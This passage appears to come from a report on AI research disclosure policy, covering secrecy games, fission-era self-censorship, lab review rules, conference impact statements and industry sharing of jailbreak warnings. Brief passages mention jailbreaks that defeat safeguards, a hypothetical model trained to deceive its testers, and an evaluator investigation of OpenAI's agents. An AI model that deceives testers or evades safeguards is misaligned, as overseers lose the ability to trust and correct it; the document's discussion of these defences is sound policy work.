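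AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, which is reasonable as long as readers remember that the lag describes the past. AISI warns that it does not predict when open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the scores do not translate directly into successful attacks. But AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

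The lag also concerns whole capabilities, so a laboratory can't use it to predict how long a particular training trick will stay secret. That could be a week if an employee talks, or several years if nobody else thinks of it. For weights, though, a developer that expects more than about half a year before others have something comparable is probably being optimistic. A delay of that length is useful if someone has planned repairs to make during it.

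### Two games that look alike

Whether developers can agree to withhold something depends on what each would gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose developers A and B have the same hazardous result, and each decides to withhold or publish it without knowing the other's choice. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, with higher numbers being better.

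| First game | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A publishes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B withholds, A gets 4 by publishing and 3 by withholding. If B publishes, A gets 1 by publishing and 0 by withholding. A does better by publishing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both publish and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had withheld. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promising to withhold does not help, because each does better by breaking the promise even if it is sure the other will keep it.

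An enforced penalty greater than 1 for publishing makes withholding the better choice in every case. Repetition can also make withholding the better choice if each developer can see what the other did. If there is at least a one-in-three chance after each decision that the two will face another like it, and a single breach ends cooperation for good, the future loss outweighs the extra point from publishing alone.

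| Second game | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A publishes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the rewards for successful restraint and for publishing alone have changed, but now neither developer wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. However, if A expects B to publish, A does better by publishing too, so mutual suspicion can leave them stuck with a payoff of 1 each. With these numbers, A should withhold as long as it thinks B is more than 50% likely to withhold. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. The players need a credible sign of each other's intentions, such as an outside inspector's report or a public commitment that would be embarrassing to drop.

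Assurance gets harder to provide as the group grows. Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but a single publication by anyone removes the benefit of everyone else's restraint, and each developer independently has a 90% chance of holding back. With seven developers, each can be 53% confident that the other six will all hold back, which is just enough to justify doing the same. With eight, confidence falls to 48%, and each should publish, even though all are fairly trustworthy and would prefer restraint.

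Real developers seem to play both games, depending on what they hold. A company that gives away weights to win users and reputation is in the first game, because its releases are worth most when rivals hold back. Researchers competing for priority are often in it too. A company with a working recipe for a weapon is closer to the second game, since publishing the recipe would bring little revenue and a great deal of legal trouble. Leahy behaved as if he were in the second game, and was content to wait as long as waiting had a point. A company that sells access to a closed model is in neither game. It loses money by publishing the weights whatever others do, so its restraint on weights is weak evidence that it would show restraint elsewhere.

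Mixed groups behave as in the first game. If A has the payoffs in the second table and B has those in the first, B will publish regardless, and A, knowing this, will publish too. A single company with a strong commercial reason to release can therefore undo an arrangement among others who needed only reassurance that everyone would hold back. So it seems fragile for willing developers to pledge restraint on the condition that others do the same, at least for open weights, where some of the strongest developers also gain the most from releasing.

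### When candour costs more than silence

The opposite problem, getting developers to disclose their own risks, has the same structure as the first game, with disclosure in place of withholding and silence in place of publishing. If every developer disclosed its failures, all of them could learn from the others, and customers and regulators could compare them fairly. A developer that discloses alone teaches its rivals without learning from them in return. It alone faces the bad headlines and the regulator's questions, while a rival with the same fault looks safer. Legal duties to disclose change this by making every developer face the same disadvantages at once.

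*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much developers disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects, including whether the company has a protocol for reporting security incidents. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, gathered the information themselves for six that did not, and let companies respond.

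In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31. Part of the overall drop comes from new and stricter indicators, so the averages are not fully comparable, but some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was among the three top scorers. Of the companies the researchers approached, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

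The scores fit the idea that companies gain little from being open. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and all scored in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid coming last but gain nothing by coming first. IBM and the other two leaders sell mainly to businesses, which perhaps ask for documentation that consumers never read. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, puts more weight on each company's own priorities than on industry-wide incentives. IBM's score of 95 supports this view, since it shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM doesn't compete at the frontier, where a disclosed training method might be very useful to a rival.

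The Index's scores don't show whether a company is hiding something dangerous or something embarrassing or valuable. Disclosing water consumption counts the same as disclosing a risk evaluation. A company could get a perfect score without being safe, and publishing a full account of its methods might even be hazardous. Still, companies scored badly on many items that would help no attacker, such as who uses their models and for what, so caution can explain only part of what they withhold.

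### Fission, 1939–40

Physicists faced both of these games within about 18 months, and failed at the first attempt. At the start of 1939 they learned from Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team was working on the same question, and raised the idea of keeping such results out of the journals.

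Joliot's team found the neutrons and published in *Nature* on 18 March. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi had similar results. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* to establish the date but asked the editor to hold them, although Fermi had little enthusiasm for secrecy. At the end of March, Szilard's circle asked the French again, this time by telegram. Joliot and his colleagues answered that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because a news service had already told the American press about related work in Washington. On 22 April they published an estimate that each split released between three and four neutrons. The estimate was too high, but it made a chain reaction look likely. By then the Columbia group had given up on secrecy and released its own papers. Two days after the French estimate appeared, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth in Hamburg wrote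 to the German military about the prospect of a nuclear explosive.

American journals went on printing fission research for another year. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British physicists protested. That year Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a committee under the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academy of Sciences. Journal editors agreed to send it papers on fission, and it advised them which to hold back. The arrangement was voluntary, and it largely worked. American journals had almost stopped publishing fission research well before the army took over the bomb project in 1942.

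Szilard had asked for much the same thing in 1939, when the physics was no less alarming. One difference was that the war made publication look like help to an enemy rather than to a competitor. The German occupation of France also removed the rival that had refused, and two of Joliot's closest colleagues took their research to Britain. In terms of the payoff tables, most of the remaining players had moved from the first game to the second.

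Szilard had relied on private letters to people who could not be sure what others would do. Breit's committee then supplied that assurance, because an author in 1940 knew that competitors' papers were going through the same committee. Journals could record when a withheld paper had arrived, so that its authors could claim priority after the war, which reduced what they lost by waiting. A handful of editors also controlled nearly all the outlets that mattered. Journal editors have no such control over AI research, so a similar committee today would miss much of what it was meant to catch.

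The war makes it hard to say how much the committee achieved by itself, or whether it could have worked in peacetime. Its success also gave a hint to the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who looked for American articles on fission in 1942, found that they had stopped, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

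## Review before publication by developers, conferences and journals

The organisation that employs an AI paper's authors is usually the first to review it, unlike with the fission papers that Breit's committee screened. The organisation's reviewers are often the only people who can still keep the paper private, because the authors may have put a copy online by the time a conference or journal looks at it.

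### A paper's route through Conjecture

In 2022 the London AI safety company Conjecture published its internal rules on dangerous information. Connor Leahy, who ran the company, had withheld his copy of GPT-2 as a student. Kosoy gave feedback on the published account. Conjecture hoped that if other organisations adopted similar rules, staff at different organisations could talk more freely, because both sides would know what they could pass on. The rules covered only information that might speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), not facts that were merely embarrassing.

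If a Conjecture researcher studying how a model works notices a way to train it faster, the researcher takes the idea to the project leader and the "appointed infohazard coordinator", a role Leahy held. The leader and the coordinator review what the project covers, what already exists in writing, who knows about it and who should, and then choose one of three labels.

| Label | Who may know | Who must agree to loosen it |
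|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list, which always includes the coordinator | Every project member and the coordinator, to make it private |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as the whole company or another laboratory | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders, to make it public |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody |

The training trick would start as a secret. Any new technical project that could conceivably make AI more capable got that label by default, and if someone asked for it, Leahy had to justify refusing. The team would move its notes to a folder that only members could open. It would also write an access document naming everyone who knew the secret and listing any details the members had agreed to share more widely. Colleagues could learn that a researcher was working on something secret, but nothing else about it.

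If the team later needed a specialist, a member would suggest a name to the project leader and then tell the others. Leahy would settle any objection, and could veto the newcomer even if nobody objected. A member who met someone with a closely related idea at a conference could listen but not discuss the secret project, even if the two might never meet again.

Conjecture kept the lists short because each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 21%. At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. A secret shared among five people who are each 95% reliable has a 77% chance of being kept.

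To publish the trick, the team would have to loosen the label twice. Conjecture was still recruiting the trusted outsiders when it released the policy, and named four well-known alignment researchers as the kind of people it had in mind. Every member of the project had to agree, so each had a veto. In the earlier example of five independent actors, a unanimity rule suppressed a good result 58% of the time, and Conjecture also added an outside vote. That figure is probably too high for real colleagues, who tend to make the same errors as one another and usually want their work published. But the rules clearly favoured silence, as Conjecture itself said.

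Under Conjecture's policy, anyone who leaked on purpose would lose their job, including senior managers, while people who reported honest mistakes could expect leniency. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, or a deputy would if Leahy was the suspect. One person therefore ran the company, helped to assign the labels and judged breaches of them. Conjecture's answer was that his reputation would be at stake, because everyone who knew the secret would see how he reached his verdict. That gives staff some protection, but it doesn't help outsiders, who wouldn't know that there had been a case.

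Outsiders could learn very little about what Conjecture was hiding. If asked directly, staff had to admit that they were following rules that kept some information secret. But the company advised them to avoid hinting that any hazards existed. It also considered even its own interest in a known technique hazardous, because that interest could draw attention to the technique.

### What other developers do

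The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies alignment, chose a stricter default. In 2018 it announced that most of its new results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Its researchers could then follow up an idea without first asking whether it would be safe to publish, but donors and other researchers had little to judge the work by. When MIRI reported two years later that its new research had made limited progress, they had to rely on its own account.

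Anthropic has described a case-by-case approach. It treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish, weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities, and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases. This avoids withholding harmless work because of a general rule. But the description doesn't specify who conducts the review or how much risk is too much, so an outsider can't check whether Anthropic has followed the policy. Conjecture's rules were stricter, but it was easier to hold the company to them.

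Google has changed its rules for publishing research several times. In 2020 it introduced a special review for papers on "sensitive topics". After it forced out two prominent researchers and rejected their work, executives promised a questionnaire to assess projects' risks and said that most papers would need no extra vetting, according to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. In 2023 Google told researchers that it would release AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

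The strictest publicly known rules are at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former staff scientists, reported a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing, and one said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025)). Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017.

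DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publication and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, told Albergotti in January 2026 that commercial pressure meant some work "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

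A six-month embargo on papers is long in a field where open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. But it doesn't stop people from changing jobs. Nolan reports that, according to the data company Zeki, 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. People at leading laboratories often told Albergotti that secrecy makes little difference to progress because staff move between companies, though Hassabis disagreed.

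The rules may also encourage the departures. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%, and Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made it less attractive. This is weak evidence, because rivals were also offering huge salaries and equity, and staff disliked the new focus on products. But it suggests that strict review can put researchers off. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, warned that talented young researchers might choose employers with no review because publishing helps their careers.

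### Safety secrecy and commercial secrecy

Outsiders who see a developer withhold a paper usually can't tell why, because developers often have both safety and commercial reasons to hide the same things. Conjecture's first examples of hazardous information were code, techniques and theories for training networks faster, which are also what a competitor would most want. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method, and cited both competition and safety. Either reason would have been enough, so the omission doesn't show how much each of them mattered.

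DeepMind reportedly blocked two papers, and it is hard for outsiders to judge why. According to Elbalad News' *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, an Arabic summary of the 2025 reporting, one described security flaws in ChatGPT, and DeepMind feared that publishing it would look like an attack on OpenAI. A source close to DeepMind said instead that the company does not block security research but follows a responsible disclosure policy, which gives the maker time to fix a flaw. Either explanation could account for the paper not appearing. If the source is right, OpenAI should have received a private warning, and the paper should have been published after the flaws were fixed. But outsiders can't see private warnings, and a paper may also go unpublished because its authors have changed jobs.

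The other paper suggested that DeepMind's Gemini was less capable or less safe than GPT-4. It is harder to think of a safety reason for blocking this one, though a detailed list of Gemini's weaknesses could have helped an attacker. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* likewise describes researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work showing Google's models performing worse. Customers choosing between models would want to know about such results.

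Independent evaluators could help if they had access to the withheld material and were free to publish their conclusions. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as of 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval of full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether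 major redactions had occurred.

That last right is valuable because a reader who knows something is missing can at least ask about it. Still, a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information a reader needs to judge a model's risk. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the two groups said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they also said that fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in future had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

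Former employees could sometimes supply missing information, but their contracts may stop them. In October 2026 researchers at DeepMind's British offices protested against a clause that barred them from criticising Google for the rest of their lives. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*, Google then told staff that it would not enforce the clause against those who leave and softened the terms for new recruits, but did not say whether it would amend existing contracts. British law already voids such terms where they would prevent certain disclosures in the public interest. One employee thought the clause might still intimidate people who were unsure of their rights.

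### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

In 2021 the Partnership on AI tried to turn these scattered practices into common norms. The summary of Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* directs its six recommendations to three groups:

- Individual researchers should disclose more information in their papers, and make it normal to discuss what their research could lead to.
- Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier in a project, and praise researchers who identify harmful ones.
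- Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences part of peer review, and set up a separate review for papers that pose risks.

The Partnership on AI gave practical reasons for acting together. A team might decide that releasing its data would be irresponsible, and a conference that requires open data might then reject its paper. A funder might have made full publication a condition of the grant. A company might delay a system to make it safer while a competitor launches a similar one without the precautions. The Partnership also foresaw a company adopting an overly restrictive policy to protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility".

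Conferences have done the most visible work on this. Several now ask authors about the effects of their research and send some papers to ethics reviewers, though some had started before the white paper appeared. Among research leaders, the best-documented change is DeepMind's tougher review, which fits the call for closer internal scrutiny but seems to serve Google's competitive position at least as much as public safety. Outsiders can't easily tell whether employers now reward people who find problems in their own work, but papers have been blocked for making a company look bad, which suggests that some employers do not.

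The white paper relied on persuasion, so employers and conferences could adopt whichever recommendations suited them. It also left the hardest part of coordination to others, since two conferences could follow its advice and still reach opposite decisions about the same submission.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS ran the main experiment in asking authors to think about harm. In 2020 it required every submission to include a section on the work's "broader impact", including its possible good and bad consequences for society. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the organisers wanted authors to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". A weak statement alone was not grounds for rejection. The conference's guidance also allowed authors to write that their work had no foreseeable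 consequence for society, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021).

Technical reviewers at NeurIPS could flag papers that raised ethical concerns. If a flagged paper also had strong technical reviews, the organisers sent it to a group of ethics advisers, as they did with 13 of more than 9,000 submissions. NeurIPS rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data. The process could have missed harmful papers, because technical reviewers may not recognise a dangerous result and papers with weak technical reviews never reached the advisers.

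Researchers soon studied the statements. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected those from the whole conference and looked at how willing authors were to discuss harms alongside benefits. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* examined a sample closely and found that authors differed in how specific and certain they were. They wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some suggested remedies. Studies like these can't show whether the requirement made anyone withhold a dangerous result, because an unsubmitted paper leaves no statement to analyse.

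The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) supported such statements at all conferences and journals but worried that they would become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. It wanted authors to consider the effects before starting a project, when they could still change it. It also suggested that publishers keep a record of papers they rejected as too risky. This would let the public see how often review stops a paper, although detailed entries could draw attention to the rejected results.

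In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist and let authors discuss social effects anywhere in the paper. The 2025 checklist has one question on whether the paper covers both positive and negative effects on society, and another on safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and give a short reason. NeurIPS rejects papers that leave out the checklist, but a "no" is not by itself a ground for rejection. Reviewers can still refer papers for ethics review.

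Other conferences followed, though some were stricter than others. CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss consequences, according to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022). An author who dislikes one conference's questions can therefore submit elsewhere.

A public list of possible misuses may also help people who want to misuse the research. The Partnership on AI asked whether authors could give reviewers a discussion of risks that the conference would not publish. This would keep authors from publicly suggesting attacks, but readers could no longer see whether the authors had taken the risks seriously.

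### Why a preprint defeats conference review

NeurIPS usually receives papers in May and announces its decisions in September. In the meantime, it lets authors post a preprint, a version that has not been peer reviewed. An author who posts in May gives readers four months to copy the method before the conference decides. Rejecting the paper on an ethics adviser's recommendation would then keep it out of the programme but would not make it private again.

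Late review can still prevent some harms. In 2020, researchers pressed the publisher Springer to drop a paper that claimed to predict criminality from images of faces, a case the Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites. Most of the danger came from a respected publisher endorsing bad science, and Springer could refuse to do that at any time before publication. Late review offers less protection against something like a working attack on a hospital's software, which can do harm without a publisher's endorsement.

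A conference could require authors to wait for its decision before posting a preprint, but many would choose a competing conference because they use preprints to claim priority and get comments. Employers are in a better position to review work because they can do it before anyone outside has a copy. They could review it even earlier by following the Partnership on AI's advice to consider consequences early in a project. Independent researchers and many academics have no such reviewer. For them, the Partnership suggested a pool of experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, to advise on difficult cases.

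### The disclosure ladder

Reviewers often need an option between publishing a paper and withholding it. Navaie's ladder starts with full publication at L0, followed by three intermediate levels. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Level | What the authors release | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data they may lawfully share, the method of evaluation and summary results | A study of whether models flatter their users publishes all its test questions |
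| L1, public with redactions | The same material without the dangerous details, and a recorded reason for removing them | A study of safeguards reports how often attacks succeeded but removes the prompts that worked |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who accept conditions | A laboratory trains a model to deceive its testers and lends the weights to two university teams that want to test a lie detector |
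| L3, delayed release | A notice now that something exists and why it is on hold, and the material later | A team announces that it can defeat several companies' safeguards, and publishes the method after they have repaired them |

Everything at L3 should eventually become public, whereas a recipe at L2 could stay with a few trusted readers permanently, so the level numbers do not simply rank information from less to more dangerous.

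The committee that signs the public log would decide on each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. They would have to record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, what precautions could reduce it, which level applies and when to review the decision. Any missing item would be a reason to refuse the restriction. Anyone could challenge the result before a second committee, at least half of whose members would have to be new to the case.

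This reverses the burden of proof at Conjecture, where a member of staff who wanted secrecy usually got it. Under Navaie's scheme, people who want secrecy have to justify it to someone outside the project. The drawback is that more people know the secret. If each person is 95% reliable, as assumed earlier, adding two outside reviewers to a five-person secret lowers the chance that it holds from 77% to 70%. That seems acceptable in most cases, since the reviewers make it much harder to pass off a trade secret as a hazard. The public notice is a bigger problem when just knowing that a result exists would help others find it. A log entry that mentions a new way to train models cheaply could prompt other laboratories to look for it, even without the details.

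Navaie does not expect developers to adopt the scheme alone, because each would have to do extra work while competitors moved faster. One proposed solution is for conferences to require it for important safety claims. Preprints are less of an obstacle to this than to suppressing dangerous papers, because authors who post an unsupported safety claim online still need the conference if they want its approval. The scheme is untested, and Navaie calls it a well-specified proposal rather than a validated intervention.

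### The Public Cryptography Study Group

American cryptographers tried voluntary review by a government agency in peacetime. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced a practical version the next year. Until then the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had dominated the subject in the United States. The NSA feared that open research would help foreign governments choose stronger codes or reveal weaknesses in codes the United States used.

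The first attempts to control cryptography research went badly. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned a professional society that its cryptography meetings might break arms export rules. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and withdrew it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked for a dialogue with academics and suggested that the agency might need new legal powers.

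In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group at the NSA's request. Its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The group's report of February 1981 recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they sent them to a journal. The agency would quickly point out anything it wanted changed or withheld and explain why, as far as secrecy allowed, and an advisory committee could consider disputes. Neither authors nor journals would have to comply.

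Davida dissented in a minority report opposing any restraint on non-governmental research in cryptography. He argued that banks, companies and ordinary people needed good codes to protect their data, and would get them only if researchers could work and criticise each other freely. He thought the NSA should protect its position by staying ahead. The majority replied that a voluntary scheme placed little burden on authors, left the decision to them and might make a law unnecessary. An author also can't know which weaknesses matter to a secret system, so a quick warning from someone who does could be useful.

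The scheme did not stop the field or give the NSA the control it wanted. Some authors sent in their papers, and the agency seldom objected, while others ignored the scheme. An annual cryptography conference began in California in 1981, and its organisers founded an international research association the next year. The work they published now protects online payments and private messages, which supports Davida's view of the benefits. The damage to intelligence gathering is harder to assess, because the agency would have kept the evidence secret.

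Even when a company cooperated, the NSA could not always keep a paper from the public. In 1989 Xerox sent the agency a paper on fast encryption software by the Xerox researcher Ralph Merkle, and agreed to the NSA's request not to publish it. But a reviewer outside the company had passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it to an internet discussion group.

Many academics would make Davida's objection to prior review of AI papers. Reviewers who keep their reasons secret are hard to argue with, and reviewers with their own interests may call any inconvenient paper dangerous. Delay also leaves errors uncorrected, and researchers may avoid subjects that bring trouble. The Partnership on AI shares much of this concern and thinks that publishing as openly as possible is usually the responsible course. It proposes identifying low-risk papers quickly, so that only a few need a slow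 review. It also notes that authors who wait can lose credit for a discovery. They could avoid this by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the manuscript that doesn't reveal its contents but would let them prove later that they had written it.

These measures reduce the burden of review but do not make the reviewer impartial. A developer that reviews its own employees' papers has a competing product to sell, which the NSA did not. The objection therefore applies most to the kind of review that most frontier research now goes through, and least to a short, voluntary check by someone with no stake in the result, especially for findings such as a working attack, where a mistake would be hard to undo.

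## Sharing safety information between competing companies

A prompt that gets round one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models too. A company that discovers such a prompt can fix its own model and stay silent, publish the prompt (which also alerts attackers), or warn its competitors privately. Private warnings are most useful when no company sees every attack. Suppose six companies each have an independent 30% chance of spotting a particular attack within a month. If all six share what they find, each company's chance of learning of the attack rises from 30% to 88%.

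### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main channel for such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit founded in July 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 every member firm signed a voluntary agreement to share certain safety information, according to the FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three categories of information, shown here with hypothetical examples.

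| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards), poisoned training data and other exploitable flaws | A company finds that its model answers dangerous questions if the user writes them in code |
| Threats | Attempts to get into a model or manipulate it, and who is behind them | A company reports the internet addresses that a group used when trying to steal weights |
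| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as weapons design, hacking or acting autonomously | A company finds that its new model can complete a network attack that defeated its previous one |

The Frontier Model Forum shares this information only with its members. According to its *Progress Update*, it planned in February 2026 to try sharing the information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this and exploring what to share with governments. A university or small developer whose model has the same flaw therefore gets no warning through this channel.

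The full agreement is not public. A commenter in the forum thread *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that outsiders can't tell how, or whether, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) enforces it. The FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) does list nine permitted uses of shared information, all related to safety or security, including testing models, improving safeguards and repairing the recipient's own systems. A member that hears of a new jailbreak could train its model to resist it, but could not use it in a sales pitch against the company that reported it.

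Little is publicly known about how members use the agreement. The FMF says that they have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this has led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts in biology and computer security. But it does not say how many warnings members have shared or give an example of a flaw that a member fixed because of one, so the public cannot tell how often the companies share information.

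In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly began using the FMF to exchange methods for detecting Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of American ones. The source is a blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, that relays reporting by Bloomberg. If the report is right, it shows rivals cooperating against an outsider who costs all of them money, though it is harder for a company to tell competitors about its own failures.

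The FMF wants to keep this channel separate from incident reporting to governments. It argues that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. That is probably true, but the drawback is that five competitors could hear about a near miss that no regulator knows about.

### Trade secrets

American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can share one with a rival under a confidentiality agreement without losing this protection, but it then relies on the rival's staff not to misuse it. An engineer who has read how a competitor trains its models can't forget it when designing their own company's next model, and the competitor would struggle to prove misuse.

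How much a company reveals to competitors depends on the kind of safety information it shares. A jailbreak reveals a weakness but almost nothing about how the model was built. A test result for an unreleased model reveals how capable it is, and perhaps that it will launch soon. A fix can reveal the most, because a method that makes a model refuse reliably may be part of its training recipe. Trade secrecy therefore interferes least with sharing warnings about attacks and most with sharing fixes, even though recipients may need the fixes more.

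Concerns about intellectual property limit access even for evaluators who don't compete with developers. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly because protecting intellectual property makes this expensive and annoying. Developers would presumably give a rival less access than they give these evaluators.

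### Liability

If a company warns its competitors in writing, a victim's lawyers could later obtain the warning. Suppose a company tells five rivals in March that its model will help people write malware, and in June someone uses the model to attack a hospital. The warning would show that the company knew of the danger. A rival that read the warning and did nothing could also no longer claim that it could not have foreseen the harm. Cautious lawyers might advise their clients neither to send such warnings nor to receive them.

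Immunity from lawsuits would remove companies' worry that a warning they share could be used against them in court, but it would also remove much of their incentive to be careful. A narrower rule would stop the warning from being used as evidence while leaving the company liable for any harm. American hospitals have had similar protection since 2005 for reports they send to patient safety organisations, though patients' medical records can still be used as evidence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposes weakening liability, and in an essay quoted by thezvi he wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. A rule that protects only the warning would be compatible with his position.

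### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law of 1890, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify using two tests, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets, rig bids or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, which means that courts condemn them without examining their effects. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Anyone who suffers a loss from an illegal agreement can sue for three times that loss.

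Good intentions are a weak defence for competitors who agree to limit competition. In the 1970s a society of American engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down for safety would face a similar objection.

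The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint ventures in which companies run experiments, test engineering techniques or exchange research information. Congress passed the first version in 1984 and later extended it to joint production and to organisations that set standards. Courts must judge ventures covered by the Act under the rule of reason. If companies notify the government within 90 days of signing and later lose a lawsuit, they owe only the plaintiff's actual loss, plus interest and legal fees, rather than three times that loss. But the Act doesn't prevent lawsuits, and it excludes exchanges about prices, costs or marketing that the research doesn't reasonably require. It probably wouldn't cover an agreement to hold back a product, since that isn't research.

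Companies that exchange test results can still each decide when to launch, but if they agree to delay, customers lose a choice that competition would have given them. Several kinds of cooperation fall between these two examples. The ranking in the table is approximate because courts have had little chance to apply competition law to AI safety.

| What competitors do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
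| Warn each other about a jailbreak | Low | The information is technical, and each company decides how to respond |
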